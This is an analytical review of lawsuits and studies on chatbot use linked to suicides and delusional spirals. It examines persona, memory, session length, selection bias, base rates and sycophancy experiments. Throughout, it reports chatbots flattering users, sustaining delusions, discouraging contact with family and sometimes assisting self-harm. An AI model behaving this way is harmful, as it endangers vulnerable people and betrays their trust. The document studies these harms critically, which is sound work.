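| User (product) | Persona | Memory | Long sessions | Isolation | Prompts to continue | Minor | Alerts without action | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
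| "Pierre" (Chai) | Documented | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged | Unknown | Absent | Unknown | Documented |
| Setzer (Character.AI) | Documented | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged | Alleged | Documented | Unknown | Alleged |
| Peralta (Character.AI) | Documented | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged | Alleged | Documented | Unknown | Alleged |
| Raine (ChatGPT) | Documented | Alleged | Documented | Alleged | Alleged | Documented | Alleged | Alleged |
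| Shamblin (ChatGPT) | Documented | Alleged | Documented | Alleged | Alleged | Absent | Unknown | Documented |
| Lacey (ChatGPT) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Unknown | Alleged |
| Enneking (ChatGPT) | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Unknown | Alleged |
| Ceccanti (ChatGPT) | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged | Absent | Unknown | Alleged |
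| Gordon (ChatGPT) | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Unknown | Alleged |
| Soelberg (ChatGPT) | Documented | Alleged | Alleged | Documented | Alleged | Absent | Unknown | Documented |
| Gavalas (Gemini) | Documented | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged | Alleged | Absent | Alleged | Documented |
| Wongbandue (Meta) | Documented | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Unknown | Documented |
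| Habib (ChatGPT) | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Unknown | Alleged | Unknown | Alleged |
| Nelson (ChatGPT) | Unknown | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Unknown | Documented |
| Woman with epilepsy (ChatGPT) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Unknown | Alleged |
| Florida State gunman (ChatGPT) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Unknown | Alleged |
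| **Documented or alleged** | **11** | **4** | **4** | **8** | **8** | **5** | **2** | **16** |

Unsafe content appears in every row, but this is partly to be expected, because families rarely blame a chatbot whose replies seem harmless. Peralta's case comes closest to an exception. The character she confided in the most told her to seek help, and the sexual messages her parents describe came from other characters.

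A persona is the next most common feature, appearing in 11 of the 16 cases and documented in eight of those. Isolation and prompts to continue each appear in eight cases, almost always as allegations. Five users were minors. Memory and long sessions each appear in four cases, and alerts without action in two.

The low totals partly reflect how little the companies have disclosed. Of the 128 cells, 56 are unknown and only 20 are documented. Memory is unknown in 12 cases and alerts in 14, so either could be among the most common features. Some cells are marked unknown despite partial evidence. For example, Gavalas's logs average about 40 printed pages a day, which suggests heavy use, but a page count doesn't show how long any one conversation lasted.

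### Features found in only one product

All four memory entries and all four entries for long sessions concern ChatGPT. That may mean little, because ChatGPT accounts for 11 of the 16 rows. Four rows chosen at random would all concern ChatGPT about 18% of the time.

ChatGPT accounts for 69% of the rows, but this does not show that it is more dangerous than its rivals. The petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco Superior Court cites a March 2025 report that roughly 72% of chatbot users had used ChatGPT. The two percentages measure different things, since many people use several chatbots, but a product that popular would probably dominate any list of cases.

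The products differed most clearly in where the persona came from. On Chai, Character.AI and Meta's apps, the company or another user had created the character in advance. With ChatGPT and Gemini, the name or role emerged as the person used the product. Rules about what characters a company may offer would therefore cover only four of the 11 personas.

### A close reading of the complaints

In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), Hanna-Riikka Roine, Anne Sigrid Refsum and Jill Walker Rettberg of the University of Bergen compared how chatbots wrote to users in several of these cases, using excerpts from the complaints about Raine, Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking and Ceccanti and focusing mainly on the first two. They also included two long exchanges whose users survived: a New York Times journalist's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, and the three weeks in which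 Allan Brooks came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics.

They used literary close reading, interpreting how passages worked as storytelling without counting how often anything occurred. They call the pattern they found "affirmative narration", meaning a story that moves forward through constant agreement. It resembles the "yes, and" rule of improvised theatre, in which an actor accepts a partner's idea and adds to it, but human actors also introduce resistance and tension, while the chatbots mostly kept agreeing.

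In this pattern, the chatbot comes across as a character with feelings and good judgement. Its replies then draw on a familiar story template, which the researchers call a masterplot, and this template gives the user a role too. The roles flatter the user and set them apart from other people.

A chatbot can sustain a false belief even when the user doubts it, as ChatGPT did with Brooks. When he worried that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT mentioned Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci, casting him as a lone inventor. When he asked for practical proof, it told him that his mathematics could break encryption and that he had to warn people. Nobody he warned took any notice, and ChatGPT then suggested that a security agency was probably watching him. In Gavalas's case, the chatbot similarly worked each failed mission into the story.

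Roine and colleagues found assurances such as "I'm here" in the excerpts from every complaint in the suicide cases. They compare replies that turned users away from their families to grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust and undermines the people who might protect the child. They also read Raine's and Shamblin's chats as the story of a lonely fighter who has earned a beautiful death. They quote an allegation that ChatGPT led Ceccanti to believe it was a conscious being named SEL, so his row in the table lists a persona.

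Roine and colleagues explain well how warmth, agreement and isolation can work together, which a table with a separate column for each feature cannot show. Their evidence for a common pattern is weaker. They acknowledge that lawyers chose the excerpts to build a case, and that Brooks, who now campaigns on the issue, probably selected his too. They had no ordinary chats for comparison. They also write that these mechanisms are present in all conversations with such chatbots. If so, the mechanisms alone cannot explain why a few conversations ended in death.

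The researchers attribute the pattern to training that maximises engagement, but no one can tell from the text of a chat why a model produced it. A model trained on a lot of fiction might continue a story in the same way without being trained to maximise engagement. A stronger study would mix chats from harmed and unharmed users and have several readers count the same patterns in both, without knowing which were which.

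The simulations by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues do not solve the selection problem either, because they are based on cases the press had reported and so share any bias in which cases it covered.

### Who chose the cases

Social Media Victims Law Center, Tech Justice Law and Edelson PC have worked on the lawsuits behind at least ten of the 16 rows. In the coordination petition, the first two write that the original suit against OpenAI "built in large part on the Character.AI case findings and claims". They were also investigating dozens of other potential claimants. Lawyers sensibly reuse a theory that has survived a motion to dismiss, so the later complaints are not independent discoveries of the same features.

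Lawyers also choose which families to represent. Suppose 100 deaths followed chatbot use, and the chatbot had an affectionate persona in 30 of them. If lawyers took half of those 30 cases and a tenth of the other 70, they would file 22 suits, 15 of them involving such a persona. The persona would then appear in 68% of the suits but only 30% of the deaths, even if it had caused none of them.

Journalists also select cases. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her secrecy is a large part of what makes the story newsworthy, so a user who had told everyone would be less likely to appear in the news.

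Someone then selects the excerpts within each case, sometimes from the few conversations that remain. Lacey deleted nearly all his ChatGPT conversations before he died, according to the complaint that Roine and colleagues cite.

The lists of features can also be incomplete, because a feature that no lawyer looks for will seldom recur in complaints. Setzer could not wake up for school, Raine often stayed up late, and Shamblin wrote that he used AI apps until 3 a.m. The petition mentions round-the-clock availability but not lost sleep, which can worsen both depression and psychosis.

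The eight state suits filed on 14 October 2026 add less evidence than eight independent suits would. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix found that they used the same counsel and that their complaints shared long passages of text. Many of the claims resemble those that states had brought against Meta, which settled in August. Much like the families' complaints, the suits present sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as signs that OpenAI was trying to build dependency.

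The eight suits should count as roughly one piece of evidence about how ChatGPT behaves. They matter more as litigation because, with Florida's suit from June, nine state courts will consider similar claims and may reach different conclusions. The states' complaints also cover more than the families' do, including OpenAI's collection of children's data, bad tax advice and autonomous agents that commit computer crimes.

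### How common are the features among all users?

Even a perfect sample of deaths would not show whether a feature was more common among the people who died than among other users. Many users probably have memory, for example. Florida's *Complaint* against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT's memory was on by default. OpenAI has not published the share of users who leave it on, so the following figures are assumptions.

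Suppose that memory was on in 18 of 20 cases, or 90%, and that 85% of all users had it on. If memory made no difference, we would expect about 17 of the 20 people to have had it on, one fewer than in the actual cases. Chance alone would produce 18 or more about 40% of the time.

The same percentages would mean more in a very large sample. People with memory on would then have a higher risk than people with it off, by this factor:

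(90 / 85) ÷ (10 / 15) ≈ 1.6

Twenty cases are too few to distinguish a factor of 1.6 from a factor of one. Even with thousands of cases, memory might not be the cause, since the people who use ChatGPT most could also be the least likely to switch memory off.

Long sessions are different because they seem to be rare. Teenagers used ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day, according to OpenAI's first report on teenage users, which the Chinese news site ifeng covered from a Reuters story in October 2026. Fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours continuously. At least four of the 16 people in the table used a chatbot for several hours in a day or a sitting. That is 25%, more than 12 times the teenage figure.

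The comparison is rough because three of those four were adults, the table also counts hours spread over a day, and OpenAI's figures date from after it introduced break reminders. People may also talk to a chatbot for hours because they are already in crisis. Still, long use distinguishes these people from ordinary users more than memory does.

The baseline for how often chatbots take on a persona has to be set separately for each product. Everyone on a role-play app talks to a character, so Setzer and Peralta were like other users in that respect. General assistants probably play a sustained friend or lover much less often, yet the chatbot had some kind of persona for seven of the 12 ChatGPT and Gemini users in the table. Lawyers and reporters are also most likely to notice cases that involve a persona.

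### How many deaths would happen anyway?

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. Assume that these people die by suicide at about the world rate, roughly 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, and that ChatGPT has no effect on them:

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year

That is about 2,000 a week. The real number could be quite different, because suicide rates vary greatly by age and country, and ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. If their suicide rate were half the world's, the total would be 54,000 a year.

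ChatGPT had fewer users when most of the people in the early lawsuits died. According to the petition, it had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, more than 200 million more than in March. Assuming an average of 600 million users, the same rate would mean about 22,500 suicides among them between April and August 2025. The first group of complaints covers five deaths from those months.

These numbers don't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the suicide rate among its current users. A 1% change in that rate would mean about 1,080 more or fewer deaths a year. The lawsuits are consistent with either effect, because prevented suicides don't lead to lawsuits.

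OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users in danger turn to ChatGPT. The table lists the estimated shares, and OpenAI has apparently not published newer ones. The last column applies these shares to the December 2026 user count, assuming they have not changed.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week at 1.2 billion |
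|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs, while the user figure counts only explicit ones. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially, and that catching enough real cases meant accepting some false alarms. Because this behaviour is rare, even a small error rate could distort the estimates. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15%.

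Even if the true numbers are much lower, a death soon after a conversation about suicide is weak evidence against the product. A log in which ChatGPT gives a suicidal person dangerous information is much stronger evidence, because a high base rate does not explain that reply.

A case-control study, the usual method for rare outcomes, could test whether these features are associated with the deaths. Researchers would match each user who died with several living users of the same age, country and psychiatric history who had also mentioned suicide. They would check whether memory, long sessions or a persona was more common among those who died. OpenAI holds the chats, but the researchers would also need death and medical records, and a lawful way to link them to the chats.

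### Access by minors

Five of the 16 users were under 18, an age group in which chatbot use is common. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 64% used chatbots. About three in ten of all those surveyed used them daily. If chatbots had no effect on suicide, and suicidal teenagers were as likely as others to use them, nearly two-thirds of teenagers who died by suicide would still have been users.

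In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 54% of teenagers said they had used chatbots for schoolwork and 12% said they had received emotional support from one. Raine and Lacey started with schoolwork and later confided in the same chatbot, so a rule that allows teenagers to use a chatbot for homework does not ensure that they will use it only for homework.

OpenAI argues that teenagers should have access to AI with protections such as break reminders and parental controls. It announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play but that some other protections had become worse. The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

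A suit filed against Google in November 2026 concerns a 13-year-old who allegedly never chose to use a chatbot. The girl, called Emma in the complaint, survived. *Emma v. Google* (2026), by her parents' lawyers at EdTech Law Center, alleges that Google's AI Mode, which runs on Gemini, appeared when she ran an ordinary search on her school-issued Chromebook. She began using it heavily in December 2025. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month, often late at night, and at one point she asked it how to stop.

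Her parents allege that Gemini convinced her that she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. They say she had no history of mental illness. They also blame Gemini 3 Flash, which was released that December and which they call Google's most dangerous model. Her heavy use began in the same month, so the dates alone cannot show whether the new model was responsible. Nor can the dates alone show whether the changes to Gemini shortly before Gavalas's death played a role in his case.

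The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) calls the suit the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI on Chromebooks. It dates the filing to Monday 2 November, while the lawyers date it to 4 November. The case moved to federal court that Wednesday, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

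An age check would probably not have helped Emma, because she was using a school account and Google already had good reason to treat her as a child. Her parents complain that Google gave pupils the chatbot anyway and, unlike with ordinary consumer accounts, withheld the full record of student chats from schools and families. Her lawyers say that Google alerted nobody. The warning came from separate monitoring software, which the school had set up wrongly. It went to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier, and the counsellor contacted Emma's parents.

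## Tests that separate the model from its setting

Unlike a lawsuit, an experiment can test one model in two settings or give two models the same conversation. Researchers have run many such tests since 2025. Most use simulated users or replayed chats, because it would be unethical to give a person in crisis a chatbot that might make the crisis worse.

### Why long conversations might be worse

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how many messages this takes or how often it happens.

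Part of the explanation may be that, as a chat grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model receives and the model's own replies become a larger share. If the model has already called the user a genius forty times, it will most likely do so again. If the developer used mainly short examples to teach it to handle crises, a chat of 500 messages will resemble little in its training.

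The model's internal workings may also change. Researchers can often find a pattern in a model's internal numbers that separates statements it represents as true from those it represents as false. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that such patterns can reorganise within a single chat. That might help explain why replies go wrong in some long conversations. It would also be a problem for safety tools that read these patterns but were calibrated on short chats.

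### What users and chatbots said in delusional episodes

The best evidence about real long conversations comes from users' own chat logs. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically, many of them from a support group. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and about 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

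A language model checked every message against 28 descriptions of behaviour. Its labels matched the researchers' majority view 77.9% of the time in a sample of 560. The researchers checked every message the model marked as suicidal or violent.

| Content of the message | Written by | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional thinking | User | 15.5% of user messages |
| Thoughts of suicide or self-harm | User | 69 messages |
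| Thoughts of violence against others | User | 82 messages |
| A claim or hint that the chatbot was sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Grand significance for the user or the user's ideas | Chatbot | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| A claim that other people admired the user | Chatbot | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. It did worse with violent thoughts, which it discouraged only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 33.3% and 17%.

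After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or the people most absorbed in the chatbot may have both written romantically and stayed for hours.

These counts describe a group that had already come to harm. Without logs from ordinary users, they can't show how unusual the chatbot's behaviour was.

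Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used 19 users' logs from the same project to ask who kept the delusions going. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, the users in 15.3% of theirs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time:

log-odds that a message endorses a delusion = baseline + (β × z for the user's earlier messages) + (β × z for the chatbot's earlier messages)

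Here z rises with every delusional message and then decays, and β is the strength of the influence. Fitting the equation separately to users' and chatbots' messages gives four kinds of influence.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Turns until half the effect has gone |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

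A delusional message from the user had a large effect on the chatbot's next reply, but nearly all of that effect disappeared within two or three turns. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker effect on its later replies, but it lasted much longer. Because these messages came close together, their effects added up. On average, they added 1.09 to the log-odds that the next reply would also endorse a delusion, roughly tripling the odds, and no other influence had a larger average effect.

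A version of the model with no influence from chatbot to user fitted the logs much less well. This counts against the view that chatbots merely echo people who are already ill, but does not prove it wrong. Events outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could have produced some of the same timing.

The finding also suggests starting a new chat as a precaution, since this removes the chatbot's earlier replies from the text it receives. Saved notes or the user can still reintroduce the story.

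### Replaying the same chats with more or less history

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned logs from 18 users into a test. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to about 20 messages long, and had other models write a reply to every user message. The original conversation continued unchanged after each reply, so every model answered the same text. GPT-5.1 judged the replies for 16 behaviours.

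To test the effect of conversation length, the researchers included more of the original conversation before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so a different mix of chats could explain part of the rise.

The researchers estimate that for every 100 extra messages, delusional replies rose by about 4 percentage points, replies that expressed a bond with the user rose by about 6, and replies that discouraged harm fell by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or assistance with harm. The estimates control for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way, so its imitation of its own earlier replies does not explain the whole effect of length.

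The Raines' lawyers call OpenAI's explanation about long conversations a distraction, and these figures partly support that view. The failure rate was already 30% before the researchers added anything, and adding 350 messages raised it by 11 percentage points.

Length also matters because a long conversation gives the model more chances to fail. Suppose it mishandles one risky message in 100, and each reply is independent. It would pass most tests that use a single message. But someone who sent it 300 risky messages would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one bad reply (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), even if the model got no worse as the conversation went on. ChatGPT's monitoring allegedly flagged hundreds of Adam Raine's messages.

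The subject of the conversation can make as much difference as its length. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared simulated users who were distressed with users who were equally distressed and also delusional. At mild distress, the delusion raised the odds of a protective reply by a factor of 1.62. When the distress was worse and involved harm, the delusion lowered the odds, multiplying them by about 0.63 (1.62 × 0.39). One small model, OLMo-3-7B, gave protective replies 37.2% of the time to users who were only distressed and 8.3% of the time to those who were also delusional.

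When asked to rate the user's distress, the models gave similar ratings in both groups, so they could recognise the distress and still fail to act on it. In the delusional conversations, the models gave protective replies less often after accepting the user's premises several times in a row. Gemini allegedly followed this pattern with Jonathan Gavalas, going along with the story for weeks and occasionally mentioning a crisis line.

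### Adding a memory of the user

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of chatbot memory using real people's chats. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States took their everyday questions to a study chatbot, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong.

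Each model answered with no history, with a student's whole conversation, or with a short profile that a model had written from that conversation. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the whole conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
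| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models in the study when it had no information about the user. With a user profile, its answers favored the user about three-quarters of the time. Gavalas upgraded to this model at about the time Google made Gemini's memory automatic. The result makes memory a more plausible factor in his case but doesn't establish that it was one, because Google's memory feature may work differently from the study's profiles and his conversations were nothing like a student's question about a quarrel.

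The profile may not be the only cause either. The prompt that supplied it also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. They also found that unrelated, machine-written chats of the same length raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama, so some of the apparent effect of memory may come from the extra text alone. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because that model often produced gibberish when given a long history and the researchers had to discard many of its runs.

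The study also measured whether two of the models slanted political explanations towards the user's views. Conversation history alone made no significant difference. The slant increased only when the model could work out the user's views.

Other experiments also found that saved memories can do more harm than a plain record of the chat. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models, using invented conversations in which the user held a mistaken belief. The memory systems produced more sycophancy than the full chat history, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the conversation. A note might keep the user's mistake but leave out the chatbot's correction, which would explain the result.

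*PersistBench* (2026) switched memory off for five models on 200 questions. Sycophancy fell substantially in all five, but a failure rate of about 30% remained. The program that judged the replies had access to the memories even when the model did not, so it may have counted as sycophancy some replies that agreed with the memories only by chance.

The results are more mixed when researchers measure the parts of sycophancy separately. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personal information made replies to posts from the same Reddit forum more hedged and more emotionally validating, but no more likely to accept the user's framing. On another set of open-ended questions, it made replies less likely to accept it. A chatbot that remembers someone could therefore become warmer without becoming more likely to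 accept their framing. Warmth was allegedly part of the danger for Adam Raine, while agreement mattered more for Stein-Erik Soelberg, who believed that his mother was poisoning him.

It is also unclear whether a model responds to information about the specific user or to any personal conversation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a design that can separate these effects by varying whether the profile given to the model matches the user or belongs to someone else, and whether the conversation history is personal or purely analytical.

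### Changing the persona

The cleanest test of a persona would run the same model with and without a companion's system prompt. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close. The researchers had a language model play six people in a suicidal crisis, from a teenage girl to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. One Character.AI model played three characters: a therapist, a best friend and a bullying cheerleader. The researchers also tested the companion app Replika and four general assistants.

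GPT-5.4 checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide or discouraging human contact. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five instances.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bullying cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
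| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The choice of character made little difference. The bully and the friend had almost equal rates, and with 120 conversations per character, chance could plausibly explain even the gap between the therapist and the friend. The common cause could be the underlying model, an instruction that all the characters share, or something else in the app. The researchers say they cannot tell which from their data. They did not run the model without a character, so the effect of having any persona at all is unknown.

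Grok scored badly while running as an ordinary assistant, so a companion persona isn't necessary for a bad score. It recognised the user's risk in 85.0% of conversations, but this evidently did not make its replies safe.

The friend became more harmful as the danger grew, averaging 10.6 harmful behaviours per conversation when the user had suicidal thoughts and 21.2 when the user had a plan. GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3.

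Another study of Replika reported much less harm. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) rated 6.2% of the app's replies as harmful in scenarios about coping with self-harm. At that rate, 20 replies would include one or two harmful ones, whereas Liao and colleagues counted an average of 12 harmful behaviours per 20-turn conversation with the same app. One reply can contain several behaviours, and the two studies used different scenarios and definitions. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as the app's true rate of harm.

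A persona can also develop without any system prompt. In the replay test by Moore and colleagues, a large Qwen model generated visible reasoning before replying to a user who believed it was sentient. In that reasoning, the model wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative, I am 'alive'", although the user may not have agreed that there was a narrative.

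### GPT-4o and its predecessor

GPT-4o is the obvious model to test with the setting held fixed. Joe Ceccanti's widow alleges that his delusions began after it replaced the earlier model, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the change of model caused them. The replay test doesn't rely on timing, because it gives each model the same conversations.

| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Sycophancy |
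|---|---|---|
| The original chats | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | About 21% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | About 21% |

GPT-4o did clearly worse than GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, which supports the plaintiffs' claim that something changed in the model itself. But GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, so it was continuing text in its own style while GPT-4 Turbo was continuing text in GPT-4o's, which may have exaggerated the difference. GPT-4 Turbo also did poorly, discouraging harm in only 13.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

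GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original chats, yet it produced far fewer delusional replies when the researchers ran it again. Much of the drop was bound to happen because they had picked stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt at such a stretch usually goes better. But the rerun also lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and memory, and may have used a different version of GPT-4o. If the missing prompt and memory mattered, the product made the model's behavior worse, and tests of the model alone understate the risk. OpenAI could check this by rerunning the same chats with the original settings and saved memories.

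### How approval can train a model to flatter

Chai used a reward model to choose among finished replies without changing the underlying model. OpenAI used ratings from users in training, which changes the model itself and can teach it to flatter users.

When a reply's training score combines several signals, the weight given to each can change which reply scores highest. Suppose a user says he has stopped taking his medication. To use invented numbers, a cautious reply might score 0.7 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted user approval, while an admiring reply scores 0.4 and 0.8.

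| Weight on user approval | Cautious reply | Admiring reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

At a weight of 20%, training favours caution. At 50% it favours admiration, though nobody has changed either signal or asked for flattery.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update praised absurd business ideas and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew it after four days and later said that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, reconstructs the episode from OpenAI's own accounts.

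OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before it launched the GPT-4o update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI went ahead because users who tried it liked it. An OpenAI model designer also said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. So even this episode, the best-documented fault in GPT-4o's training, came partly from how the model was deployed.

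The withdrawn update explains little about the deaths. Raine died two weeks before it came out, and most of the other users had been talking to ChatGPT for months before or after the four days it was available. The update matters mainly as an example of how OpenAI repeatedly revised GPT-4o under the same name. Any account of a particular chat therefore has to establish which version produced the replies.

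### The models that came after

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, OpenAI said the new model gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. According to The Decoder, a later update raised compliance with the company's rules from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis, and from 77% to 91% on those related to suicide. OpenAI said the updated model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. The company wrote the rules and ran these tests itself, but the replay results also show a large improvement by GPT-5.4.

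Newer, larger models are not always safer. In the replay test, the small GPT-5.4 Mini produced fewer delusional replies than the full GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a bond with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no statistically clear difference.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, sent one a day in November and December 2025. The fictional sender was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and gradually became psychotic. Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat the sender's state as a possible clinical problem.

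Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the problem on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models never did. Neither version of GPT-5.1 advised the man to stop talking to the chatbot, even after recognising the problem. Haiku gave that advice from day 3 on, which the researchers regard as premature. They ran only one conversation per model, so a second run might have changed the order. The messages became more disturbed as the conversation grew longer, so the test cannot separate the effect of their content from the effect of length.

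Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly in all three tests that gave it a history, and best of five in the one comparison that gave it none. A company that tested it only with single messages would have had good reason to approve it. A memory profile raised Gemini's sycophancy rate by 45 points but made no significant difference to GPT-5.1's, so the harm memory does depends on the model. On questions like these, Google could have reduced the problem by leaving memory off or using a model that memory did not sway.

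### What simulated users cannot show

In a replay or a fixed script, the user's next message is the same whatever the model writes, so the model's replies can't calm the user or make things worse. Such tests measure what models write, but they don't directly measure how the replies affect people.

Researchers can have another model play the user and respond to each reply, as Liao and colleagues did, but that model's reactions are only a guess about how a suicidal person would behave. *AI Psychosis* (2026) based its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts because the researchers did not have their chatbot conversations. If such a simulated user starts to write more delusionally, that shows how one program responds to another, not that the person behind the posts would have become more delusional.

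Simulated conversations are usually short as well. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early test of how models respond to delusions, used 12-step conversations, and its researchers expected longer ones to be more harmful. Results from the replay test have since supported this for some behaviours. But 350 extra messages are still few compared with Raine's use in April 2025, when he was sending more than 300 a day.

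The programs that judge replies can also miss harmful ones. In the simulations by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, the judge received a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation. Such a judge might have passed the reply that encouraged Sewell Setzer to come home, which looked harmless on its own.

### Comparing short and long memory

Companies could run much better tests, because they have the real memory systems, the old model versions and the logs. Georgetown Law (2025) published a proposal in November by three former US consumer-protection officials. They want AI companies to run controlled experiments comparing short and long memory, and to publish the results. They also ask for research on whether memory reinforces unsafe ideas about subjects such as self-harm and conspiracies, and on how session length affects sycophancy. They doubt companies will do this voluntarily,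 because the answers might conflict with how the companies make money.

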